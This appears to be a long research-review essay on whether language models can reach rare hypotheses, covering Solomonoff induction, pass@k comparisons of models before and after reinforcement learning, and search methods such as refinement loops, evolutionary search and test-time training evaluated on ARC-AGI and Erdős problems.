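A simpler experiment shows averaging most clearly. Researchers trained networks on bits whose probabilities depended on a varying number of earlier bits. An efficient algorithm can calculate the exact Bayesian average over all rules of this kind, and the largest transformer matched it. So a network can learn to weigh a large family of rules without proposing them one at a time. However, this network had trained on that family, and transformers failed when the sequences grew from 256 to 1,024 symbols.

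Training on random programs is also unlikely to include any particular rare hypothesis. The networks saw about 64 million sequences, but a particular 40-bit program turns up once in 1.1 trillion draws. The chance that training included it is about one in 17,000, so the network could predict its output only by generalising from other programs.

An informal one-week project in 2025 ran the test in the opposite direction, giving outputs of random programs to GPT-2 models that had trained on ordinary text. The GPT-2 models predicted the next bit much better than simple statistical models did, and nearly as well as a transformer trained on such outputs. But that transformer had trained for only 52,000 steps, compared with 500,000 in the original work. Most of the sequences were short, and larger GPT-2 models were not consistently better. The project did not establish whether the models approximate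 Solomonoff induction or do something else that works on these sequences.

### Do language models approximate Solomonoff induction?

Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that in-context learning in large language models could be a sign of a "rough approximation" of Solomonoff induction. This is a reasonable loose description of how models continue short, simple patterns, but it is much less informative about any particular rare rule.

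The Solomonoff prior depends on the choice of universal machine. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that almost any computable way of drawing random programs, so long as it gives every program some chance, is equivalent to this prior on some universal machine. The choice of machine can therefore give almost any rule a high or low prior probability. Saying that a model approximates Solomonoff induction, without specifying the machine, puts hardly any limit on the probability of the four-operation rule.

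On an ordinary machine, the programs for a shift of two and a shift of three differ by a single number, so they have nearly the same length. GPT-4's accuracy on the two shifts differed by a factor of 38. This suggests that familiarity in human text matters far more than program length, though accuracy isn't a direct measurement of the model's prior. The bias toward familiar tasks is often useful, since people mostly ask about things others have written about.

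The other difficulty is that a model does a fixed amount of computation per token, while Solomonoff induction includes every program, however long it runs. The guarantee that 40 bits of evidence can overcome a 2^-40 prior comes from including every program, so it doesn't apply to a model that resembles Solomonoff induction only on common patterns.

### Finding a simple rule from examples

Randomly chosen rules offer a more direct test because a model has no reason to be familiar with them. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama, 2025) samples finite automata with three states and a three-letter alphabet. There are only 78,786 of these, so specifying one takes about 16 bits.

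In the labelling task, a 0 or 1 follows each letter of a 30-letter string, and the model has to supply the last label. In a shorter example, if the rule is "an even number of *a*s", the string *abca* becomes *a*0*b*0*c*0*a*, and the missing label is 1. In the completion task, the model sees 30 strings that the automaton accepts and has to complete a new one.

| Method | Completion | Labelling |
|---|---|---|
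| Vote of all automata that fit the examples | 100.0% | 96.4% |
| Matching the last five symbols | 91.7% | 93.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.8% | 86.9% |
| o3-mini | 81.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-5 | 77.9% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5, told the form of the rule (best prompt) | 87.5% | 96.7% |

The vote is a small version of the ideal Bayesian, with equal prior weight on every automaton. Its scores show that the examples contained enough evidence. Yet GPT-5 did worse than a simple method that finds earlier occurrences of the last five symbols and copies what followed.

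On the labelling task, telling GPT-5 that a three-state automaton produced the labels raised its accuracy to 96.7%, about the same as the vote's. The prompt didn't specify which three-state automaton, so GPT-5 had to find a good enough hypothesis and apply it. Asking it to think step by step without telling it about the automaton made no difference. The most likely explanation is that GPT-5 could use the evidence once the prompt had narrowed the candidate hypotheses.

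The completion task fits this explanation less well. The same description lowered GPT-5's accuracy to 66.0%, and only a version that described the automaton as a house with coloured rooms raised it to 87.5%. An ideal Bayesian would not be so sensitive to wording. Gupta and colleagues tested GPT-5 on only 30 automata, so its scores are uncertain by several percentage points.

*InductionBench* (Hua, Wong and colleagues, 2025) also found that the most advanced models then available struggled to infer string-processing rules from examples, even for the simplest classes of rules tested. In *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, by contrast, older models often proposed good rules but then failed to apply them. Whether a model fails first at inferring a rule or at applying it seems to depend on the kind of rule, and models released since GPT-5 may do better at both.

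## What repeated sampling shows before and after reinforcement learning

Unlike evidence in a prompt, reinforcement learning changes a model's weights and therefore its learned prior. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts many problems, an automatic check marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. Researchers disagree about whether this lets a model solve new problems or only reduces the number of attempts it needs on problems it could already solve. To test this, they give a model the same problems before and after training and sample hundreds or thousands of attempts at each.

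### Training needs some successes

Most of these experiments use GRPO (group relative policy optimization) or a close variant. For each problem, the model writes a group of attempts, often eight. Attempt i earns a reward rᵢ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training compares it with the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε)

Here r̄ is the group's average reward, σ is the standard deviation of its rewards, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive A more probable and attempts with a negative A less probable. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its A is about 2.65 and each failure's is about −0.38. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every A is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning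 Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this happens most often on the hardest problems, where the model most needs new ways of reasoning.

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, calculates that a group of eight attempts has a 43% chance of containing no success if each attempt succeeds with probability 10%, and a 92% chance if each succeeds with probability 1%. Zhou's training runs used about two million attempts each. If every attempt in a run had gone to the four-operation rule, which has a success probability of 2^-40 per attempt, the chance of at least one success would have been about one in 540,000.

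Training can be very effective once the model produces some correct answers. Wu and colleagues analyse an idealised form of RLVR that balances reward against distance from the base model. On each problem, this update multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a fixed factor. A factor of 1,000 would raise a success probability of one in 1,000 to about one half. The update never lowers the chance of success on any problem, however many attempts the model gets. The observed losses must therefore come from something the idealisation leaves out, such as small groups of samples or training on one problem changing the answers to another.

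### Pass@k curves that cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. For mathematics, they mainly used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 3.1 at 8 billion. They sampled 128 attempts per question on most of the larger mathematics benchmarks and 1,024 on two small sets of competition problems, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

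The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt per question. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. With 128 attempts per question on Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the questions than its trained version. Results on programming and visual reasoning followed the same pattern.

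The gap at large k grew as training went on. The table gives the percentage of questions solved by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that Yue and colleagues trained with GRPO on part of Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems. They tested it on other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500, an easier benchmark.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
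|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

The crossing is common but not universal. Yue and colleagues also compared six training algorithms, and all six trained models beat the base model on MATH500 at 256 attempts. Three also beat it on the Omni-MATH test problems, though by less than one percentage point.

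Yue and colleagues argue that the base model already contains the trained model's reasoning. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 questions, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In one range of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that its starting model had missed.

Their other argument relies on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model, averaged over its tokens. On two AIME problems, the trained model's responses had about the same perplexity under the base model as the base model's own most typical responses. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a response of 1,000 tokens with a perplexity of only 1.2 has a probability of about 10^-79. The comparison shows that the trained model writes in a way that is typical of the base model, but not how often the base model would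 reach the right answer by writing that way.

### Questions kept, gained and lost

Wu and colleagues sort questions by whether the base model and the trained model each solve them in at least one attempt. A question is kept if both models solve it, gained if only the trained model does, lost if only the base model does, and never solved if neither does. Their benchmarks cover mathematics, science, logic, factual questions and code. They drew between 1,024 and 8,192 attempts per question for most models, but 256 for OLMo, which they tested only on mathematics.

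| Trained model | Parameters | Kept | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 1 billion | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |
| ProRL, version 2 | 1.5 billion | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron | 7 billion | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 7 billion | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron | 14 billion | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus | 14 billion | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

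Losses exceed gains in every row, but some of these changes are noise. If a question's success probability is one in 8,192 both before and after training, and the model makes 8,192 attempts each time, the question has about a 23% chance of being counted as a gain and the same chance of being counted as a loss. Chance alone would therefore produce roughly equal numbers of gains and losses, so it can't plausibly explain 48 gains against 175 losses. But if each changed question were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least as uneven as Phi-4's 16 against 23 would occur about a third of the time.

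Most of ProRL's improvement came on questions that the model could solve both before and after training, given enough attempts. On a hard set of graph-colouring problems, which require colouring points so that no two linked points match, training raised one-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%. With 2,048 attempts per problem, both the base model and the trained model solved them all. On a set of dice problems, the trained model solved everything within 32 attempts per problem, while the base model needed 8,192.

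With 8,192 attempts, the trained model solved no dice problems that the base model couldn't, but with 32 attempts, training raised the share solved from 10% to 100%. The base model can also overtake the trained one as the number of attempts grows. On a task about counting legs, the trained model solved 28% of problems with one attempt, compared with 4% for the base model, but with 1,024 attempts it solved 30%, compared with 40%.

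Training can improve a model without causing losses as large as RLVR's. Wu and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same dataset, one with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate written solutions, and the other with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On Minerva, the DAPO model scored 40.8% with one attempt and the fine-tuned model 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the fine-tuned model scored 66.9%, the base model 63.2% and the DAPO model 55.2%. Compared with the base model, fine-tuning gained 97 questions and lost 46 over five of the six benchmarks, while DAPO gained 45 and lost 110. On the sixth, AIME 2024, fine-tuning made no net difference and DAPO solved one more question than the base model.

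Yue and colleagues found something similar with distillation, in which a model trains on reasoning written by a stronger one. Their distilled 7-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every number of attempts. Both results suggest that the network's expressive power did not limit RLVR, since other training produced weights for the same network that solved more questions.

### Evidence that training extends reach

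The developers of ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) claim that long enough training does expand what a model can solve. Their method tries to keep the model exploring by penalising it for moving away from a reference model and periodically resetting that reference. As Wu and colleagues describe this position, coverage shrinks mainly in specialised domains where the base model was already well trained, and RLVR can expand it substantially elsewhere. Four of ProRL's developers also co-wrote Wu's paper.

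Wu's counts partly support this claim. Of the 48 questions that version 2 gained, 39 were outside mathematics. The first version of ProRL also kept its lead on three types of puzzle up to the largest number of attempts tested. On graph colouring with 20 points, the base model solved none of the problems in one or two attempts, while ProRL solved 88% in one. At 4,096 attempts, the base model had reached 90% and ProRL 100%. On the boxnet task, ProRL still led by 49% to 35% after 16,384 attempts.

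Wu and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that the base model could carry out the separate operations but rarely combined them into a complete solution, and training made it do so reliably. This fits the theory of Barzilai and colleagues, in which a model efficiently learns from rewards to chain known operations if using the right operation at each step clearly improves its chance of success. The other is that the model learned during training to write answers in the format the verifier accepts. ProRL had trained on data from the same collection of puzzles and generally followed the expected format, while the base model often did not. Wu and colleagues clarified the instructions and accepted more formats before counting gains, so format is unlikely to explain all the remaining gains, but they have not tested either explanation directly.

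Such gains are still possible even though groups in which every attempt fails provide no signal, because a model can learn an operation from problems it sometimes solves and then use it on one it has never solved. Any real improvement on new test questions has to come from this kind of transfer. But the lack of signal does imply that the training set must include some related problems that the model can already solve.

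Cai and colleagues designed a curriculum around this requirement. They first sample up to 256 attempts at each training problem and sort the problems by how many attempts the model needs to reach its first success. They then pick ten problems that the model barely solves and ten just beyond its limit, and fine-tune the model on a teacher model's solutions to them. Finally, they run GRPO on a range of problems that includes some the model can solve. They repeat the cycle three times.

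Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the curriculum raised average pass@256 on three mathematics benchmarks by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Two of the benchmarks, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, have only 30 questions each, so a single question changes the score on either by 3.3 points. Part of the gain came from the teacher, which supplied solutions that the models had rarely or never found. In the four-operation puzzle, the equivalent would be showing the model the answers to a few similar puzzles before it practises. The result is good evidence that a little outside help can start learning that rewards alone would not.

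None of these experiments shows RLVR finding something as improbable as the four-operation rule. After 8,192 failed attempts at a question, the probability of success could still be as high as about one in 2,700, roughly 400 million times the probability of that rule.

### Why success falls at large k

The trained model may do worse than the base model at large k because its answers are less varied. Yue and colleagues tested this by raising the trained model's temperature, a setting that makes its choice of tokens more random, until its output was as random as the base model's. The trained model improved slightly but still did worse than the base model at large k. Wu and colleagues found that ProRL's choice of individual tokens had become more random on average while its final answers had become more concentrated, which can happen when a model varies its wording but keeps reaching the same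 answer.

Zhou attributes the losses to small groups of attempts. If a base model can solve a question only with an approach it rarely uses, most groups will contain no success, so nothing reinforces that approach. Meanwhile, training on other questions changes the shared weights and makes the model's outputs more uniform. The rare approach may disappear before the model samples it often enough for training to reinforce it.

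This account predicts that losses will be concentrated on questions that the base model rarely solves, which Zhou defines as those with a success probability between about 0.2% and 10% per attempt. In three training runs with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, GRPO reduced pass@256 on these questions by 39 percentage points on average. Zhou then changed how training handled questions on which eight base-model attempts had all failed. These questions no longer contributed a reward signal and instead pulled the model back towards its original behaviour. With this change, the loss disappeared. On the Omni-MATH test problems, the modified method raised pass@1 from the base model's 10.2% to 29.0%, and pass@256 from 69.1% to 73.0%.

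The mechanism is plausible, but the figures need independent replication. One of the paper's tables lists 654 lost questions for the rarely solved group alone, while another lists 201 for all questions. The base model's scores also match those of Yue and colleagues to the first decimal place, as do GRPO's average scores on Omni-MATH at 1 and 256 attempts, although Zhou reports much longer training.

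Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, derives the crossing from a mathematical model. In this model, a policy is a set of weights over strategies that all questions share, and training moves weight towards the strategies with the highest average success. Suppose strategy A always solves nine questions out of ten, and strategy B always solves the tenth but none of the others. A base model that uses each strategy half the time has a pass@1 of 50%, and with ten attempts per question it solves 99.9% of them. If training raises A's share to 99.9%, pass@1 rises to about 90%, but the trained model still solves only about 90% of the questions with ten attempts.

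Liu proves that if each strategy solves some questions that no other strategy can, any change that raises pass@1 must make at least one question harder. If the hardest questions also depend only on strategies with below-average success, the base model must overtake the trained one with enough samples. But if one strategy is at least as good as every other on every question, training can improve pass@1 without making any question harder.

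Liu concludes that reinforcement learning cannot widen a model's reasoning frontier, but this goes further than the theorem supports. The theorem assumes a fixed list of strategies, each with a fixed chance of solving each question, and training can change only how often the policy uses them. This assumption excludes the possibility ProRL's developers argue for, that training can improve a strategy or assemble a new one from parts. Even a fixed list may include strategies so rare that no realistic number of samples would find them until training made them more frequent.

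Zhou's modified method beat the base model at every number of attempts tested, up to 256. This is consistent with Liu's theorem, which guarantees only that the curves cross at some number of attempts, and that number could be greater than 256.

### What pass@k leaves out

Dragoi and colleagues prove that pass@k is a weighted average of their own measure, Cover@τ, over all reliability thresholds τ:

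pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) × Cover@τ dτ

At k = 1, all thresholds have equal weight. At k = 256, the weighted average threshold is only about 0.4%, so the score depends almost entirely on whether a model ever succeeds.

Whether the base model or the trained model scores higher can depend on the measure. Dragoi and colleagues used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on five kinds of mathematics problem and tested it on variants unlike those in training. On one kind, a probability task, the base model was clearly ahead when one correct answer in many attempts was enough, but its score fell sharply when at least 2.5% of attempts had to be correct. Averaged over all five kinds, the base model solved 14.9% of problems in at least 20% of attempts and 1.1% in at least 80%. After GRPO, these figures were 22.7% and 12.0%.

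Lucky guesses probably don't explain the whole crossing. The curves also crossed on programming problems, where passing every test by guesswork is nearly impossible. Yue and colleagues also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems each model had solved, 25 per model. At least one attempt had correct reasoning for 24 of the base model's problems and 23 of the trained model's. The evidence from AIME 2024 is thinner. The base model had sound reasoning for five of six hard questions, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. Wen and co-authors propose a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@k, which requires both the reasoning and the answer to be correct. According to Wu and colleagues, RLVR looks better on such measures.

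The appropriate measure depends on how someone will use the model. A search that can check thousands of candidates with a reliable verifier needs only one success, so losing even rare correct answers is a real disadvantage. The trained model is usually better for a person who asks once and cannot check the answer, because that person needs reliability.

Whether a problem counts as "never solved" also depends on the number of attempts. The base model failed on 59% of the 20-point graph-colouring problems with 1,024 attempts, but on only 10% with 4,096. A study that stopped at 1,024 would have counted many problems as solvable only after training, when the base model could also solve them.

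Pass@k counts correct answers reached by any method, so it also doesn't measure how likely a model is to produce a particular hypothesis. In Wu's idealised analysis, each correct response keeps its share of the total probability of correct responses. If one unusual method makes up 1% of correct responses and overall accuracy rises from 10% to 90%, the method's probability rises from 0.1% to 0.9%. Real training doesn't guarantee this, and could make a common method dominant and remove the unusual one without lowering pass@k, as long as the question remained solvable. To test whether a model can reach a particular idea, an experiment would have to count how often that idea appears in the responses.

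### Models larger than 32 billion parameters

The largest models in these comparisons have 32 billion parameters, and most have between 1 and 14 billion. In Wu's counts, the net loss of solved questions was about 5% for ProRL and less than 1% for the two 14-billion-parameter models. Larger models may lose less, but these models also differ in their training methods and data, and the 14-billion-parameter models had fewer unsolved questions left to solve.

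The effect of much more training is just as uncertain. Coverage kept falling in the runs that Yue and colleagues followed to 450 steps. When they increased the group size from 8 attempts to 32, the trained model did slightly better at large k, but the base model still overtook it. They leave open whether larger-scale training could change the result. Comparing ProRL's two versions doesn't resolve the question, because gains and losses both rose by 12, from 36 to 48 and from 163 to 175.

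Testing a frontier model the same way would require the checkpoint from just before reinforcement learning and thousands of attempts per question from both versions. Companies rarely release that checkpoint for their most capable models. Outsiders therefore can't tell from a frontier model's high score after training which of the problems it solves were already within reach of its base model.

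## How feedback, tools and updates during a search extend its reach

In the repeated-sampling experiments, every attempt started from the same prompt and the same weights, so a failed attempt had no effect on the next one. Many systems that tackle hard problems instead use the result of each attempt to decide what to try next, and the probability of the right hypothesis can then rise during the search. If attempt t succeeds with probability p_t when all earlier attempts have failed, the chance of success within k attempts is

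1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_k)

If the four-operation rule starts with a probability of 2^-40 and every failure doubles it, the search takes at most 41 attempts, compared with about a trillion on average if the probability stays constant.

How much feedback shortens a search depends on how much each failure rules out. A verifier that returns only "wrong" eliminates one rule out of 2⁴⁰, which hardly changes the probability of any other. To double the probability of the right rule, the feedback has to eliminate rules that hold half of the remaining probability, and the model has to adjust its proposals to match.

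### Revising an attempt after a test

Much of the evidence comes from ARC-AGI, a series of reasoning benchmarks that François Chollet started in 2019 and the ARC Prize Foundation now runs. In the first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver gets two tries to produce the output grid for a new input. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) identify the refinement loop as the main development of that year's competition. A refinement loop improves a program or model in small steps, guided by a feedback signal.

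In a simple loop for these tasks, the model writes a rule as a program, ordinary software runs it on the example pairs, and the mismatches go into the prompt for the next attempt. Only the prompt changes between attempts. The company Poetiq built a harness (software that manages a model's prompts, tools and memory) to run such a loop with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Accuracy on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 31% at $0.81 per task to 54% at $31 per task. That $31 would have paid for 38 separate attempts at each task, so the two scores don't show how much of the gain came from feedback and how much from extra spending.

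A model can also revise its work within a single chain of thought. On one ARC-AGI-1 task, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens and the more expensive Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000. When a model revises this way, its only feedback may be its own judgement, which is less reliable than running the rule on the examples. Chollet and colleagues add that a refinement harness still needs a model with enough knowledge of the domain. If the model never proposes anything close to the right rule, there may be nothing useful to refine.

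### Keeping and recombining partial solutions

A loop that revises one attempt can get stuck on a bad idea. Evolutionary search keeps a pool of candidates, scores them, and has the model alter or combine the better ones. Jeremy Berman's ARC entry evolved rules written in plain language, and Pang's evolved Python programs while building a library of useful pieces.

Such a library can make a long hypothesis much more probable. If the search has stored "double every number, then reverse the list" as a single operation, the four-operation rule needs only three choices. With 1,025 equally likely operations for each choice, the rule's probability is about one in a billion, roughly 1,000 times higher than before. But something must first lead the search to store that pair, such as its usefulness in an earlier puzzle.

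Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, applies evolutionary search to mathematics and engineering. The user supplies a starting program and an evaluator that gives any program a numerical score. The system puts earlier programs and their scores into a prompt, language models propose changes, and a database stores promising results for later prompts. The models' weights stay fixed. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the standard method derived from Volker Strassen's 1969 work. The language models improved a program that searched for this method numerically, so they did not have to write the method directly and may have been extremely unlikely to generate it as text.

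Evolutionary search needs a score that rewards partial progress. If the verifier for the four-operation rule returns only "right" or "wrong", every candidate in the pool gets the same score until one is right, and the search has no basis for keeping one over another. A misleading score can be worse, because the search will discard useful parts and keep whatever exploits the evaluator's mistakes.

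### Calling programs that enumerate cases

A model with access to a computer can also write a program that tries every possibility. Writing out every four-operation rule in a trace would take trillions of tokens, but an ordinary program that tests ten million rules a second would finish in about 31 hours. The model then only has to propose the enumerating program, which is short and familiar, so the correct rule's prior probability no longer matters.

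The model still has to specify the right set of operations, because the program can't find a rule that uses an operation outside that set. Enumeration also quickly becomes impractical as rules get longer. A fifth operation would raise the running time from 31 hours to about three and a half years.

Models now write such programs for unfamiliar tasks. ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests of OpenAI's flagship model from September 2026, including some with a harness called PRO-LONG that let it run code. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program for finding paths, then added one for combat and another for the patrols. It wrote a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened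 in the game. The comparison matters because a planner with the wrong rules will choose bad moves without any sign that they are bad. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since the people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter.

### Updating weights on the problem at hand

The earlier definition of reachability is for a fixed set of trained weights. It still applies to a search that updates the weights if θ stands for the starting weights and the updates count as part of the search method, with their compute included in the budget.

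The three highest-scoring entries in the 2025 ARC competition used test-time training or repeatedly refined their answers. Test-time training adjusts a model's weights on the example pairs of the task it is solving. The winning team, NVARC, combined it with large amounts of synthetic training data and scored 24% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, at $0.20 per task. A related system, SOAR, trains a language model on the records of its own evolutionary searches. Chollet and colleagues report that this improved the performance of open-source systems on ARC-AGI-1 by up to 52%.

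Test-time training is expensive for large models and can overfit when a task has only a few examples, as Macfarlane and Bonnet (2024), in *Searching Latent Program Spaces*, point out. Their Latent Program Network keeps its weights fixed during the search and adjusts a short list of numbers, z, that represents the current guess at the rule. An encoder turns each example pair (xᵢ, yᵢ) into a first guess, and the network averages these guesses. It then changes z step by step so that its decoder becomes more likely to produce the known outputs:

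z_k = z_{k−1} + α ∇ Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, z_{k−1})

The gradient ∇ shows how to change all the numbers in z at once, and α sets the size of the step. Sampling z at random becomes exponentially less efficient as z gets longer. Turning on the gradient search doubled the network's performance on tasks unlike those in training. The search can still settle on a poor guess if it starts in the wrong place, and it can find only rules that the decoder has learned to carry out.

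As described earlier for RLVR, weight updates based on rewards get no signal from a group of attempts that all fail. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof addresses this by generating many easier variants of a hard problem, such as special cases and simplified versions, and training on them while the search continues. It writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Success on the variants can make the steps that the original problem needs more likely. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, but it took days, while contestants had hours.

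TTT-Discover (2026) trains an open-weight language model by reinforcement learning on a single problem. Its training objective favours the best attempts over a good average because the user needs only one excellent solution to that problem. Its main test problems have numerical scores, such as the running time of a program or the tightness of a mathematical bound, so attempts that fall short of a record still earn different rewards, and training can reinforce the better ones. Neither method would help with the four-operation rule if the verifier returned only "right" or "wrong" and the model couldn't solve any related puzzle.

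Some searches succeed without a pretrained prior. CompressARC, another competition entry, trains a network of 76,000 randomly initialized weights on a single puzzle, with a preference for short descriptions of the data. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, taking about 20 minutes on each, but only 4% on ARC-AGI-2. These results show that a network's design and a preference for simplicity can make some rules reachable, though far fewer than the best pretrained systems find.

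### Chollet's account of o3

In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on a set of ARC-AGI-1 tasks with 6 samples per task, and 87.5% with 1,024. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, had scored 5%. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet explains the jump by comparing a language model to a store of small programs. He argues that older models could retrieve and apply a program that matched the prompt, but could not recombine programs for a new task.

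Chollet explicitly speculates that o3 searches over chains of thought, each of which acts as a program in natural language. In this account, the base model serves as a learned prior over these programs, and an evaluator model presumably guides the search. He sees two weaknesses in such a system. First, a chain of thought can't be run like code, so another model has to judge it and may judge badly on unfamiliar tasks. Second, he thought that o3 depended on chains of thought labelled by human experts.

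The scores are consistent with Chollet's account but don't establish it. Reinforcement learning could have made individual long chains of thought more reliable without any separate evaluator, and sampling 1,024 of them would still raise the score. Prior exposure may also have helped, since OpenAI had trained the tested model on 75% of the public training tasks. Drawing about 170 times as many samples roughly halved the failure rate, from 24.3% to 12.5%, but raised the cost from $26 to $4,560 per task.

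By January 2026, Chollet and colleagues thought that AI systems could reliably automate tasks if the pretraining data covered the necessary knowledge and the task gave verifiable feedback. They also doubted that the first two ARC benchmarks were still as novel as intended. While solving one task, Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct ARC colours for the numbers in the grids, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Familiarity with the format would make the right rules more probable from the start, but Chollet and colleagues could not measure how much it helped.

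### The same weights in two harnesses

On ARC-AGI-3, the results for GPT-6 Astra depend heavily on the software around the model. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations so that the model can continue from them. The table gives scores on the semi-private games and the cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars.

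| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra did better in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Sol benefits from the same features. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that, with them, Sol solved all six levels of a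 game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

The most likely explanation is that the adapter helps the model keep its hypotheses. A player who has worked out what a lever does needs to remember it in later turns. In the Standard harness, the model must write the discovery in its notes or work it out again, which uses tokens. On games solved under both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens. A larger budget also didn't always raise the Standard scores, since Astra did worse with low effort than with none.

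With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels. Each action in a game gives the player a new observation, so this is good evidence that Astra learns from few observations. We can't tell how many hypotheses Astra considered between actions, because its reasoning is hidden. ARC Prize cautions that the games are deterministic, with fixed rules and goals, and that a near-perfect score doesn't prove general intelligence.

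### Open problems under a fixed budget

Unlike games with known solutions, open problems test whether a system can find something that nobody has published. When companies announce that AI has solved one, they often leave out how many problems it tried and what the attempts cost. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, September 2026) reports a test that sets the number of problems and the budget in advance. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of problems posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 conjectures that he considered especially interesting and difficult. Each system had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt.

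A pre-release version of Astra resolved two of the 68, and four other models resolved none. The cost works out to about $10,000 per solution. Astra's prices were not yet public, so its runs had a larger budget than intended. Adamczewski and Bloom later corrected for this by counting only solutions that cost at most $300 at the final prices, which excluded a third solution. They also made less systematic attempts with larger budgets and different settings. Across all attempts, which cost over $220,000, Astra resolved five.

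| Problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931 and concerns sets of n whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. Powers of two, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, have this property, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that it can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ if n is large enough.

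These results measure reachability for a whole system with a budget. The system succeeded in all six attempts at problem 74, so its chance of success per attempt was probably above 60%. But every attempt was a search lasting hours, in which Astra could run code, consult an offline collection of papers, delegate work to copies of itself and test its proof in Lean. Nobody measured how probable the key idea was before the search began. The idea might have been likely from the start, or feedback might have led the model to something it would almost never have proposed directly. To find out, researchers could sample many first proposals without tools and count how often the idea appears. For problem 74, they would have to count several ideas, since the six disproofs seem to contain three distinct arguments.

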